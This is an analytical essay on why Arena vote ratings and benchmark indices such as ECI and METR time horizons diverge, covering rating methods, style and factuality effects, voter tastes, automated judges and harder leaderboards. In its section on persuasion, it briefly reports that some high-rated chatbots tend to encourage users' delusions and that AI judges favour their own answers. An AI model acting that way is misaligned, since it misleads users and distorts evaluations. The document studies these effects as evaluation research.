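Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, showed that Elo can even rank players in the wrong order when their head-to-head results give a clear one. For example, player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best by direct comparison, but Elo ranks player 2 first because player 2 has the better total record.

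Combining voters with different tastes shrinks rating gaps, just as combining easy and hard prompts does. If half the voters prefer model A 80% of the time and the other half prefer model B 80% of the time, the models would be 241 points apart in each group's ratings but tied in the combined ratings. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted ratings to about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. The ratings were much further apart within single languages and language families than in the combined data. Small groups of votes can produce extreme ratings by chance, which probably exaggerates the contrast, although ratings from random groups were much less spread out. Grouping by task alone made little difference, so Arena's task categories may not separate hard prompts from easy ones very well. Mixed tastes could explain a slowdown only if the voters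 or their prompts had become more varied.

### The missing vertical axis

Arena votes can show fast progress or none, depending on which ones are counted. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The average model on the site at the end of that period would be expected to score 78% against the average model at the start. Yet voters marked both answers as bad in 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Voters had become harder to please, as the share of "both bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month when the same two unchanged models were compared again, even among voters the researchers could follow over time.

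Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI capability. Calling progress fast or slow requires a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of improvement, as equal steps in Celsius are equal changes in temperature. Test scores don't have this property. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

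Epoch AI describes ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a steeper trend means faster progress. Lewis replies that the spacing between models comes from the logistic curve in the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of one, that curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well but would space the models differently.

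The choice of curve has little effect on the overall results, as Lewis concedes. The more serious objection is that ECI assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

The tests have also changed along with the models. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. ECI may have accelerated in 2024 partly because its tests shifted towards those strengths. METR's task set could have a similar problem, because it combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the fit may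 have correctly accounted for the steeper slopes.

ECI rises in a straight line, while time horizons curve upwards unless plotted on a logarithmic axis, but the two show nearly the same progress. When Epoch AI launched ECI, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. ECI's rise of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's recent estimate of 131.

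Lewis suggests that the growth may be exponential because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady gains in ability become repeated doublings in hours. On METR's tasks, each extra 6% of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that the steady doubling follows almost automatically from the logistic fit. A commenter replies that many other curves fit the success rates and give the same exponential trend, so the choice of a logistic curve cannot be the whole reason.

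Measuring capability directly in hours also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, that one update would have added more than all earlier AI progress combined.

### Do hours of human work settle the matter?

Time horizons are at least measured in a unit that has meaning outside the test, unlike ECI points. Employers pay for work by the hour, and a four-hour job is twice as long as a two-hour one, regardless of the curve fitted to the results.

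Time horizon has limits as a unit of progress, as a researcher who co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper explained in a January 2026 note. Doubling the time horizon does not double how much work people can automate, because the remaining failures may take longer to fix. Results also depend heavily on the kind of work, and METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. They also depend on which people are timed. According to Lewis, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's code. But if everyone were faster by the same factor, every time horizon would shrink by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same.

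Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, doubts that time is a common unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that does not make Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. One reply in the discussion of Scholl's essay is that the trend is an observed regularity, which is useful if it predicts what later models can do, whether or not time measures difficulty.

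That reply works for forecasting similar tasks, but it does not make hours a measure of general capability. Arena ratings also have a real unit, the chance of winning a vote, and there is no fixed way to convert between that and hours.

### What survives a change of scale

Some claims about progress do not depend on the choice of scale. Any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher preserves the order of the models, ties between them, the date on which one overtook another, and any period with no change. But it can change the distances between scores, and therefore how fast progress appears.

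Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. That is true in ECI points, but another scale that ranks the models in the same order could give a different ratio. Time horizons have the same problem. A doubling time of 131 days is 1.5 times as fast as one of 196 days when progress is measured in doublings per year. But a two-hour horizon would grow by about 12 hours in a year at the faster rate and about 5 at the slower one, so progress measured in hours gained is more than twice as fast.

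The slowdown on Arena relative to ECI also depends on how the two scales space their scores. Stretching the upper part of Arena's scale would remove it. The drop in Arena points gained per ECI point could therefore mean only that the relationship between the scales is curved.

The order of models on ECI and Arena gives better evidence than the slopes do that the two measures respond to different things. If both scales rose with a single underlying capability, every pair of models would be in the same order on both, apart from errors in the scores. But GPT-5.6 Sol is about 6 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on ECI and 18 points below it on Arena. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 are almost tied on Arena but clearly apart on ECI, and rescaling cannot separate a tie.

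Win rates can also be interpreted without a capability scale. If a new leader's chance of beating the leader from a year earlier has really fallen from about 63% to 58%, voters now prefer the newer model less often, whatever has happened to its capability.

### Rival explanations

Five explanations could account for the divergence, and more than one may be right.

Ordinary prompts may be too easy for a better model to win many more votes. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* quoted an early version of this idea in 2024, which was that the votes are a good guide to models' tone and handling of simple prompts, but not to complex reasoning or coding. In the calculation above, this would mean that $h$ has become small. If so, the same models should be further apart on harder prompts, and the top ratings should rise faster there. Easy prompts should produce more ties and near-even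 votes. Ratings would also start rising faster again if visitors brought harder tasks to the site.

Another possibility is that voters cannot see the improvement. A visitor may be unable to tell a correct proof from a plausible wrong one, or may not run the code. Here the prompts leave room to win, but $w$ is low. Harder prompts alone would then not widen the gaps and might narrow them. Better judges, whether experts or ordinary voters who could test the results, would widen the gaps on the same answers. If this explanation is right, voters should also miss factual errors and give weight to tone and formatting. Voters' ability to pick the stronger model did not generally decline up to August 2024. Chen and colleagues found that when the models were unchanged, the stronger model's share among votes for one of the two answers stayed flat through 2024. But their data end before the slowdown,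 so they cannot show whether voters can tell the newest models apart.

Developers may also be training less for chat preferences and more for coding and long agentic tasks. If so, the divergence should be widest at the companies that changed their priorities most, and models with similar benchmark scores could have very different arena ratings. A version tuned for conversation should gain votes without gaining much on benchmarks, and a company could recover its rating quickly by changing its training.

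Benchmarks may also overstate general progress, in which case the slower arena trend is closer to the truth. The three earlier explanations, by contrast, are compatible with benchmark gains being real and general. Epoch AI found its acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. Scholl expects this bias in benchmarks generally, because developers can train on tasks that have a clear test of success. If this explanation is right, models should improve less on new, private tests than on familiar public ones, and less still in messy real work. Experts judging such work should see only modest improvement, even with plenty of time to check it.

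Finally, the rating method may create the slowdown. If the Bradley-Terry fit is compressing the scale, as in the example with ten generations, new leaders should still beat their predecessors about as often as before in direct battles, even while the rating gaps shrink. A fit to only recent models should then show larger gaps between them. If changes in Arena's procedures are responsible, the ratings should shift when those changes were made, and refitting all the votes with one method should remove the slowdown.

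"Both bad" votes could also narrow rating gaps if the rating method counts them as ties. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes cast for one answer, and all other votes are "both bad". If the "both bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, as Chen and colleagues observed in 14 unchanged pairs, the stronger model's lead would fall from about 101 points to 91, even though it still won two-thirds of the votes cast for one answer. However, Gostev found that "both bad" votes have become rarer among the top models. That should have widened the gaps between those models, unless ordinary ties replaced the "both bad" votes.

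## What voters reward when they choose an answer

An arena vote records which answer a visitor preferred, but not why. Researchers can estimate the reasons by checking what winning answers have in common, such as length, tone or accuracy. If accuracy has little effect on how people vote, a model could become more accurate without its rating rising much.

### Length, formatting and tone

In mid-2024 the small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high on Arena, while Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to test whether presentation was the reason. The method adds four features of each answer to the Bradley-Terry fit: its length, and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ becomes

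$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

where $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the strengths of the two models, each $z$ is the difference between their answers on one feature, and each $\gamma$ is that feature's effect on votes. The differences are relative to the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

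The fit estimates model strengths and style effects together. If long answers win more often than the models' strengths predict, the estimated effect of length rises and the estimated strengths of models that write long answers fall.

Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these are effects per standard deviation, as is usual, then between equal models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of battles. That is equivalent to about 43 rating points, compared with about five for the same advantage in lists. When the fit included all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

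Tone seems to matter less than the raw votes suggest. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a language model label the tone of answers in Arena battles and added tone and emoji to the fit. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. Once the fit allowed for length, formatting and which models were competing, a very positive tone had an effect of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Most of the raw advantage probably came from other qualities of the very positive answers.

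The estimated effect of one feature depends on which others the statistical model includes. LMSYS estimated the effect of lists at 0.111 when it left out length, more than three times its estimate with length included. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, and also measured readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. It too found that many of the effects of formatting, length and language overlapped.

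Style control can correct too much or too little for style. Explaining its reasoning may make a model's answer both longer and better. LMSYS acknowledged that the method cannot fully separate length from quality, so it may attribute some of the improvement to length. It also misses any feature that nobody has measured, such as flattery or false confidence, and it subtracts an average effect even though people differ in what they like.

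Voters' taste for style does not appear to have changed just before the arena slowdown. The effect of length was almost the same in August 2024 and April 2025, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that style effects stayed fairly stable in votes up to July 2025.

### How much accuracy counts

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, jointly estimated how votes depended on an answer's factual accuracy, 13 features of its style and which model wrote it. They used 128,317 English-language battles between 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10.

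| Difference between two otherwise identical answers | Chance that a voter with average tastes picks the first | Equivalent rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% | about 175 points |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% | about 50 points |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% | about 70 points |
| Has a table, against no table | 54% | about 30 points |

Accuracy had the largest effect, but mostly when accuracy was low. Voters usually reject an answer with serious errors. When one answer is good and the other perfect, a moderate difference in length can matter more than the difference in accuracy.

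This pattern would slow arena gains even if accuracy kept improving steadily. A model that raised all its answers from 3 to 7 would gain about 175 points against an unchanged rival, but raising them from 7 to 10 would add only about 50. In this sample, 40% of answers already scored 10 and about 15% scored 3 or less. As models stop giving very bad answers, they have less room to make the improvements that voters reward most. Gostev reported a decline in "both bad" votes among top models, which suggests that this has been happening.

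The estimates do not show why voters respond so weakly to differences in accuracy among high-scoring answers. Voters may miss small errors, or notice them and not mind. The last few points on the judge's scale may also reflect trivial faults. Claude Opus 4.8, which rescored a sample of the answers, agreed with the original judge, GLM 5.2, on most high scores but often disagreed on intermediate ones. Noise in the scores makes accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

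A single battle is also weak evidence of which model is more accurate in general. Differences between models' average scores accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was variation among answers from the same model. The more accurate model therefore often gives the less accurate answer.

Voters still respond to capability that the accuracy score does not measure. Models with higher benchmark scores won more votes than their accuracy and style could explain. Ten extra points on an index of seven benchmarks corresponded to a 53% win rate, although Fradkin and colleagues caution that such models may also have had more training for conversation.

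### Arena's audit of two million claims

In July 2026, Arena published *Factuality in the Arena*, an audit of its own battles. It covered more than 2 million claims. Over 1.3 million came from about 130,000 Text Arena battles, and the rest from about 40,000 battles on Search Arena, the leaderboard for models that can search the web.

Arena sampled battles at random and used an automated system to split each answer into claims. It kept only claims that were objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. A team of AI search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated those probabilities against claims with verified labels. The answer with the higher average probability won the "factuality battle", and a wider margin counted as a stronger win.

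An answer that made no checkable claims tied with one whose claims were mostly true and beat one whose claims were mostly false. If neither answer made a checkable claim, the battle counted only for the human vote.

Arena then fitted one set of ratings to both kinds of result by minimising

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

with a small correction for stability. Each $L$ measures how badly the ratings fit one set of results, and $w$ is the factuality weight. At $w = 0$ the ratings depend only on votes, and at $w = 1$ only on the fact-checks. Arena's default is 25%, which it says is enough to keep an inaccurate model from reaching first place. The adjustment is optional, however, and the main Text Arena ratings do not include it.

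In 76% of Text Arena battles, at least one answer made a checkable claim. Answers averaged five claims, and the system judged 87% of claims true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual, and most of the top models lost points as the factuality weight rose. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gained or stayed level. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. OpenAI's models are strong on factuality, which voters barely reward, and this helps explain why they do better on ECI than on Arena.

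But in the audit, only OpenAI's models had become steadily more factual, so it does not show that voters missed large factual gains across all developers. Google's and Anthropic's models had stayed at about the same level for a year, and Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on Text Arena must therefore come from something other than factuality. The audit predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6, so it cannot show whether the newest models have changed the pattern.

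The audit measures only part of what makes an answer correct. An answer with nine true asides and a false conclusion would score about 90%, and omitting an essential fact doesn't lower the score. A cautious model can also keep its score high by making fewer claims, which is why Arena combines the checks with votes. Many benchmark gains are in proofs and code, where an answer may contain few facts that a web search could confirm.

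Automated fact-checkers also make mistakes. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) tests language models on the separate stages of fact-checking, beginning with breaking up a complex claim and planning the checks. A mistake at this stage can lead to a confident verdict on the wrong claim. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a true claim as one that credible internet sources support, which is a weaker standard when those sources are out of date or disagree.

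The audit also differs from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis that measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it lacks the correct answer. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a guessing rate of 100%, even though 90% of its answers are true. A developer's models can therefore do well in Arena's audit and badly on this test.

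### Who votes, and on what

LMArena released 140,000 conversations that visitors had between 17 April and 25 July 2025. They were in over 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English. One prompt can count in several of the categories below.

| Category | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37% |
| Coding | 26% |
| Instruction following | 21% |
| More than one turn | 18% |
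| Long query | 13% |
| Creative writing | 12% |
| Mathematics | 7% |

Hard prompts and coding had grown, while instruction following, mathematics and creative writing had shrunk. Some of this came from a change in the language model that labels the prompts. LMArena attributes most of the fall in instruction following to the new labeller, which is stricter about that category. The published error rates imply that the new labeller would mark about 20% more prompts as hard if the prompts had not changed. LMArena gives no such comparison for coding, so that increase is harder to dismiss as an effect of the new labeller.

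This makes it less likely that visitors started asking easier questions just as the rise in ratings slowed. But a prompt that was hard for the models of 2025 may be easy for those of 2026, so the share of prompts that separate the best models could still have fallen.

A redesign of the site may have had a more direct effect on how evenly votes split. On 27 May 2025, Arena launched a new interface that let people continue a conversation after voting. The site then picks two new models and gives both the winning answer from the previous round. About 30% of votes in the new interface came from these later rounds. Because both models build on the same earlier answer, their replies may be more alike, which would bring the votes closer to even.

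All the Gemini models scored lower when LMArena included the later rounds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. Gemini models did better in later rounds if the previous answer had come from another Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the leaders at the time, so this change could have caused a one-time drop in the top rating in mid-2025.

### Whether voters agree with one another

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) compared individual voters' model rankings with the overall ranking. They used an early Arena dataset with 13,383 users and selected the 115 who had voted in at least 25 battles. They ranked the models twice for each voter, once with Elo and once with Bradley-Terry.

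With Bradley-Terry, the average correlation between a user's personal ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users. But with Elo, the same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43. The formula cannot change people's tastes, so at least one of these figures must depend heavily on the method.

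The personal rankings also rest on very few votes. These users submitted 59 different prompts on average, and the researchers' prediction model covered 20 AI models, so each model would appear in about six battles per user. A model with a 60% chance of winning each battle would win half or fewer of six battles about 46% of the time. Rankings from so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had the same taste. The rankings did show some real pattern, since a person's topics and writing style helped predict their ranking, but the test included only 18 users.

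Fradkin and colleagues estimated the spread of tastes across the whole sample instead of producing separate rankings. About 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. Answers with a table won slightly more often overall, but 42% of users preferred answers without one. Some of this spread may come from the same person wanting different things on different days, because the analysis treated every battle as independent.

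The researchers then simulated a service that generated answers from ten models and chose the best one for each user and prompt. Users preferred its choice to Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 65% of the time, compared with 54% when the service chose based on the prompt alone. Yet the models it chose averaged 63 on the benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the gain came from having ten answers to choose from, since an answer chosen from ten attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro alone won 61% of the time.

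Personal taste should matter more as models become equally competent. Most people vote against an answer that is plainly wrong, but when both answers are good, the choice depends more on whether a voter likes tables or long explanations. Opposite preferences cancel out in the rating, so Arena gains could slow even if the voters stay the same.

### Automated judges

AutoEval, which Arena launched on 30 July 2026, predicts votes with a reward model trained on millions of earlier votes. To rate a new model, Arena collects its answers to real prompts, uses the reward model to predict votes on them, and combines those predictions with human votes on other models.

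Arena trained one version of its reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking of those models had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, it picked the better one over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points it was always right. Voters must therefore have wanted much the same things after April as before, although Arena reports that tastes drift and that it has to update the reward model.

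AutoEval does not show whether voters are right, because Arena trained it to agree with people. It has probably learned their preference for long answers and probably misses many of the errors they miss. Arena also reports that obvious failures have become rarer and that the remaining differences between models have become more subtle.

General-purpose language models judge answers differently from voters. Arena found that its reward model was 8–10% more accurate at predicting votes than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven AI judges with Arena voters and found that all seven weighed length, creativity and bold text differently from the voters.

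These judges are not a neutral check on the voters. In a study published on 30 September 2026, Arena found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. That could be favouritism, but *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong model might prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated its own answers 0.86 points above others' on average, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

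### Persuasion and missed errors

When arena ratings rose faster than forecast in mid-2025, one proposed explanation was that models had become more persuasive. Voters often cannot check an answer, so they may reward the one that sounds right. Supporters of this explanation noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whose ratings were well above the forecast, did badly on Spiral-Bench, which tests whether chatbots encourage users' delusions.

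The evidence for this is weak. Two models have high ratings and tend to encourage delusions, but one may not have caused the other, and the shift in Arena's scale explains part of the excess. Fradkin and colleagues found that, with accuracy held fixed, assertive phrases lowered an answer's chance of winning by about one percentage point and tentative phrases lowered it by about 2.5 points.

The hypothesis also has to explain why ratings later rose too slowly. One possible explanation is that the best models had all become about equally convincing, so further gains in accuracy no longer changed many votes. But this does not follow from the original argument.

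There is better evidence that people miss errors, whether or not the model is persuasive. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators judged deliberately flawed answers and rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities improved language models' judgements but did not significantly improve crowd workers'. This suggests that crowd workers rated inaccurate answers too highly partly because they lacked the knowledge to spot the errors, not just because they gave other qualities more weight.

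Expertise makes a difference in real conversations too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations, most of which were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is tiny, but it shows two reasons why accuracy might not win votes: many conversations contain few facts, and users may not know when a fact is wrong.

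Experts and voters agree more often than chance. In *Search Arena* (2025), three experts judged 100 battles between models with web search, and agreed with the original voters 68% of the time when neither side called a tie. Suppose experts would prefer a new model in 70% of battles, and voters agree with them 68% of the time whichever model the experts prefer. The new model would then win only 57% of the votes, and its lead would shrink from 147 rating points to about 50. Some of the disagreement may come from taste, so the disagreement rate does not measure how many errors the voters missed.

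Voters notice large errors and reward models that avoid them, so the claim that they cannot see improvement is too strong. But there is good evidence that they respond much less to the difference between a good answer and a perfect one, and OpenAI's gains in factual accuracy have brought its models little benefit on Arena. The detailed vote data end in July 2025, so they show how votes could flatten as models improve, but not how much of the later slowdown happened this way.

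## Votes on harder tasks: expert prompts, coding and agents

Arena also runs leaderboards where people judge harder work than everyday chat, such as answers to specialist questions, working web applications, and multi-step tasks done by AI agents. If ordinary prompts are too easy to separate the best models, these leaderboards should show wider gaps between the same models. They do, but by very different amounts, and the leaderboards also differ in ways other than difficulty.

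### Expert prompts

Arena Expert, launched in November 2025, is a version of the text leaderboard that counts only votes on expert-level prompts. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* explains that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads each prompt without the answers and judges whether it shows an expert's reasoning and framing. About 5.5% of prompts qualify. The older Hard category covers about a third of prompts and requires at least six of seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. For example, a question about removing algae from an aquarium counted as hard but not expert, while a probability problem requiring an answer to ten decimal places counted as expert.

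Model ratings are further apart on expert prompts. Small samples can exaggerate a spread by chance, so LMArena drew 20 random samples from all prompts and from the Hard category, each with as many votes as the Expert category had.

| Prompts | Average spread of the top 30 models | Chance that the 1st beats the 30th |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56 points | 58% |
| Hard | 66 points | 59% |
| Expert | 84 points | 62% |

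The three sets of votes come from the same site, with the same interface and kind of vote, so they are fairly clean evidence that the mix of prompts narrows the gaps on Text Arena. But the effect is modest. If the top model wins 90% of battles where voters see a difference and half of the rest, voters would see a difference between the 1st and 30th models on about 20% of all prompts and 30% of expert ones. On most expert prompts, votes would still split evenly, either because both models answer well or because voters cannot tell which answer is better.

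The choice of prompts matters much more for some pairs of models. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from 1 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by five points on general prompts but led it by 105 on expert ones. Its chance of beating Grok 4.1 in a battle rose from 49% to 65%.

OpenAI's models show that votes on general prompts can hide progress from one generation to the next. When Arena Expert launched, LMArena also published a leaderboard that gave equal weight to the eight largest occupational fields. GPT-5 led the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o by only four points on that leaderboard. On the Expert leaderboard, GPT-5 ranked sixth, while ChatGPT-4o was outside the top 30 and so at least 37 points behind. In November 2026, Text Arena ranked ChatGPT-4o 101st and GPT-5 113th.

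The Expert ranking was also close to the ranking on GDPval, a set of workplace tasks that professionals judge. Five models appeared on both. Assuming GDPval used the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1, the rankings differed only in the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were four points apart on Expert, well within the margin of error.

LMArena calculated an "expert advantage" for 139 models by subtracting each model's general score from its adjusted expert score. The median was +15 for the 42 reasoning models and −9 for the other 97. Part of this difference probably comes from the models' age and size. For example, Google's non-reasoning models averaged −29, but they include its small open Gemma models, which scored between −33 and −70. Claude Opus 4.5 allows a closer comparison because it was rated both with and without reasoning. Its advantage was larger without reasoning (+85)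 than with it (+52).

Counting only expert prompts would have made progress look faster at OpenAI but slower at Google and xAI. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and its o3 and o4 reasoning models had advantages of +14 to +35 on expert prompts, while the GPT-4 family had −13 to −39. Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage of +9, compared with +14 to +40 for the Gemini 2.5 models, so its lead over them was smaller on expert prompts than on general ones. Grok 4 had an advantage of +22, and its successor, Grok 4.1, had −25.

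Expert prompts are also too rare to have much effect on the main rating. A model that won 65% of expert battles and half of all others would win 50.8% overall, a lead of less than six rating points.

Difficulty may not be the only reason for the wider gaps. People who write expert prompts may also be better judges of the answers, and LMArena points to experts' higher standards. But the label is based only on the prompt, so it doesn't establish that the voter is an expert. A request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory was labelled expert, though a student could easily have written it.

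### When voters reject both answers

Ratings cannot show whether two models have improved together. If both make half as many mistakes as before, each may still win half of their battles, leaving the rating gap at zero. The share of votes that mark both answers as bad does change, because it depends on how good the answers are and not only on which is better.

Gostev's figures for this share give rough limits on how often a single top model fails. If two models each failed independently on a fraction $f$ of prompts, both would fail on $f^2$ of them. The recent "both bad" rate of about 9% would then mean that each model failed on about 30% of prompts, down from 41–45% when the rate was 17–20%. The true failure rate is probably lower, because some prompts are hard for every model, which makes failures coincide. It cannot be below 9% on average, since each "both bad" vote counts as a failure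 for both models.

Chen and colleagues found, using unchanged pairs of models, that voters have become harder to please. Voters' questions have also become more difficult, so the fall in rejections probably understates how much the models improved. The fall is good evidence that top models kept improving in ways voters could see, even while the gaps between them stayed small.

Arena's newest source of votes, battles that interrupt an ordinary chat, does not show how often visitors dislike both answers. Arena counts only votes that pick one of the two, and if a visitor skips because both are bad, it discards the result.

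### Code Arena: voting on something that runs

On Code Arena, a visitor describes a website or application and two anonymous models each build one. The visitor compares the results and votes, and Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that an earlier version, WebDev Arena, showed applications to voters even when they contained errors. The tasks are harder than those on Text Arena, but failures are easier to see, because even someone who cannot read code can tell that a page is blank or a button does nothing.

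The top Code Arena rating rose much faster than the top Text Arena rating in spring 2026. The March figures below are from Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026), a summary of Arena's results, and the June figures are from a newsletter by Doroshenko.

| | Text Arena | Code Arena |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 leader, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,502 | 1,548 |
| June 2026 leader, Claude Fable 5 | 1,510 | 1,665 |
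| Rise | 8 points | 117 points |

Arena fits each leaderboard separately, and either scale may have shifted between March and June. Comparing models on the same leaderboard at the same date avoids that problem. In June, Fable 5 led second-placed Claude Opus 4.7 by 98 points on Code Arena, which implies a 64% chance of winning a head-to-head vote. On Text Arena, it was almost level with Opus 4.6.

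That 98-point June lead rested entirely on votes that Arena later dropped. In July, Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on Code Arena and three other leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July.

Fable 5's lead was smaller or absent elsewhere. Doroshenko reports that it led by 68 points in data visualisation, 23 in websites and 17 in 3D work on Design Arena, a separate site with Elo ratings for generated designs. It ranked fifth of 29 on Arena's own leaderboard for questions about documents. Its large Code Arena lead may therefore be due more to Anthropic's strength in coding than to a general effect of hard tasks.

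Voters do seem to reward applications that work. In a November 2026 study, Arena had AI agents operate applications as a user would and judge how the applications behaved. Training a model with only those judgements as its reward raised its score by 50 Arena points.

### Agent Arena: outcomes instead of votes

Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models without battles. A user gives a whole task to one agent, which can run commands, search the web and write files. In one week, Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks. The largest groups were writing code (17.5%), research (10.8%) and planning (10.6%). Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and users downloaded more than 50,000 files from their workspaces that week.

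At launch, Arena measured five signals in each session. It has since changed most of them, according to its changelog and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Arena's updates.

| Signal at launch | What it measured | Change by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | New name, Task Completion |
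| Praise vs complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | None |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | Covers every turn, so a model gets credit for needing no correction |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from a failed one | Measures failures per command; new name, Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | Retired, because top models now rarely do this |

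Arena assigns models to sessions at random. If users chose their own, they might give the hardest jobs to the strongest models, which would then look worse than they are. Random assignment makes each model's sessions similar on average, so differences in results can be attributed to the model. For each signal, the effect of model $m$ among $M$ models is

$$\text{effect}(m) = E[Y(m)] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} E[Y(k)]$$

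where $Y(m)$ is the result a session would have with model $m$, and $E$ is the average over sessions. The second term is the baseline, an average over all models with equal weight. Arena estimates these averages from the sessions each model received, with more weight on recent ones, and then averages the effects across signals.

This baseline changes when new models are added. Suppose three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. The average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model with an 80% success rate is added, the average rises to 65% and the first three effects fall to +5, −5 and −15, although those models' success rates are the same. A leaderboard like this can understate progress, because the best model's score is relative to a field that is also improving.

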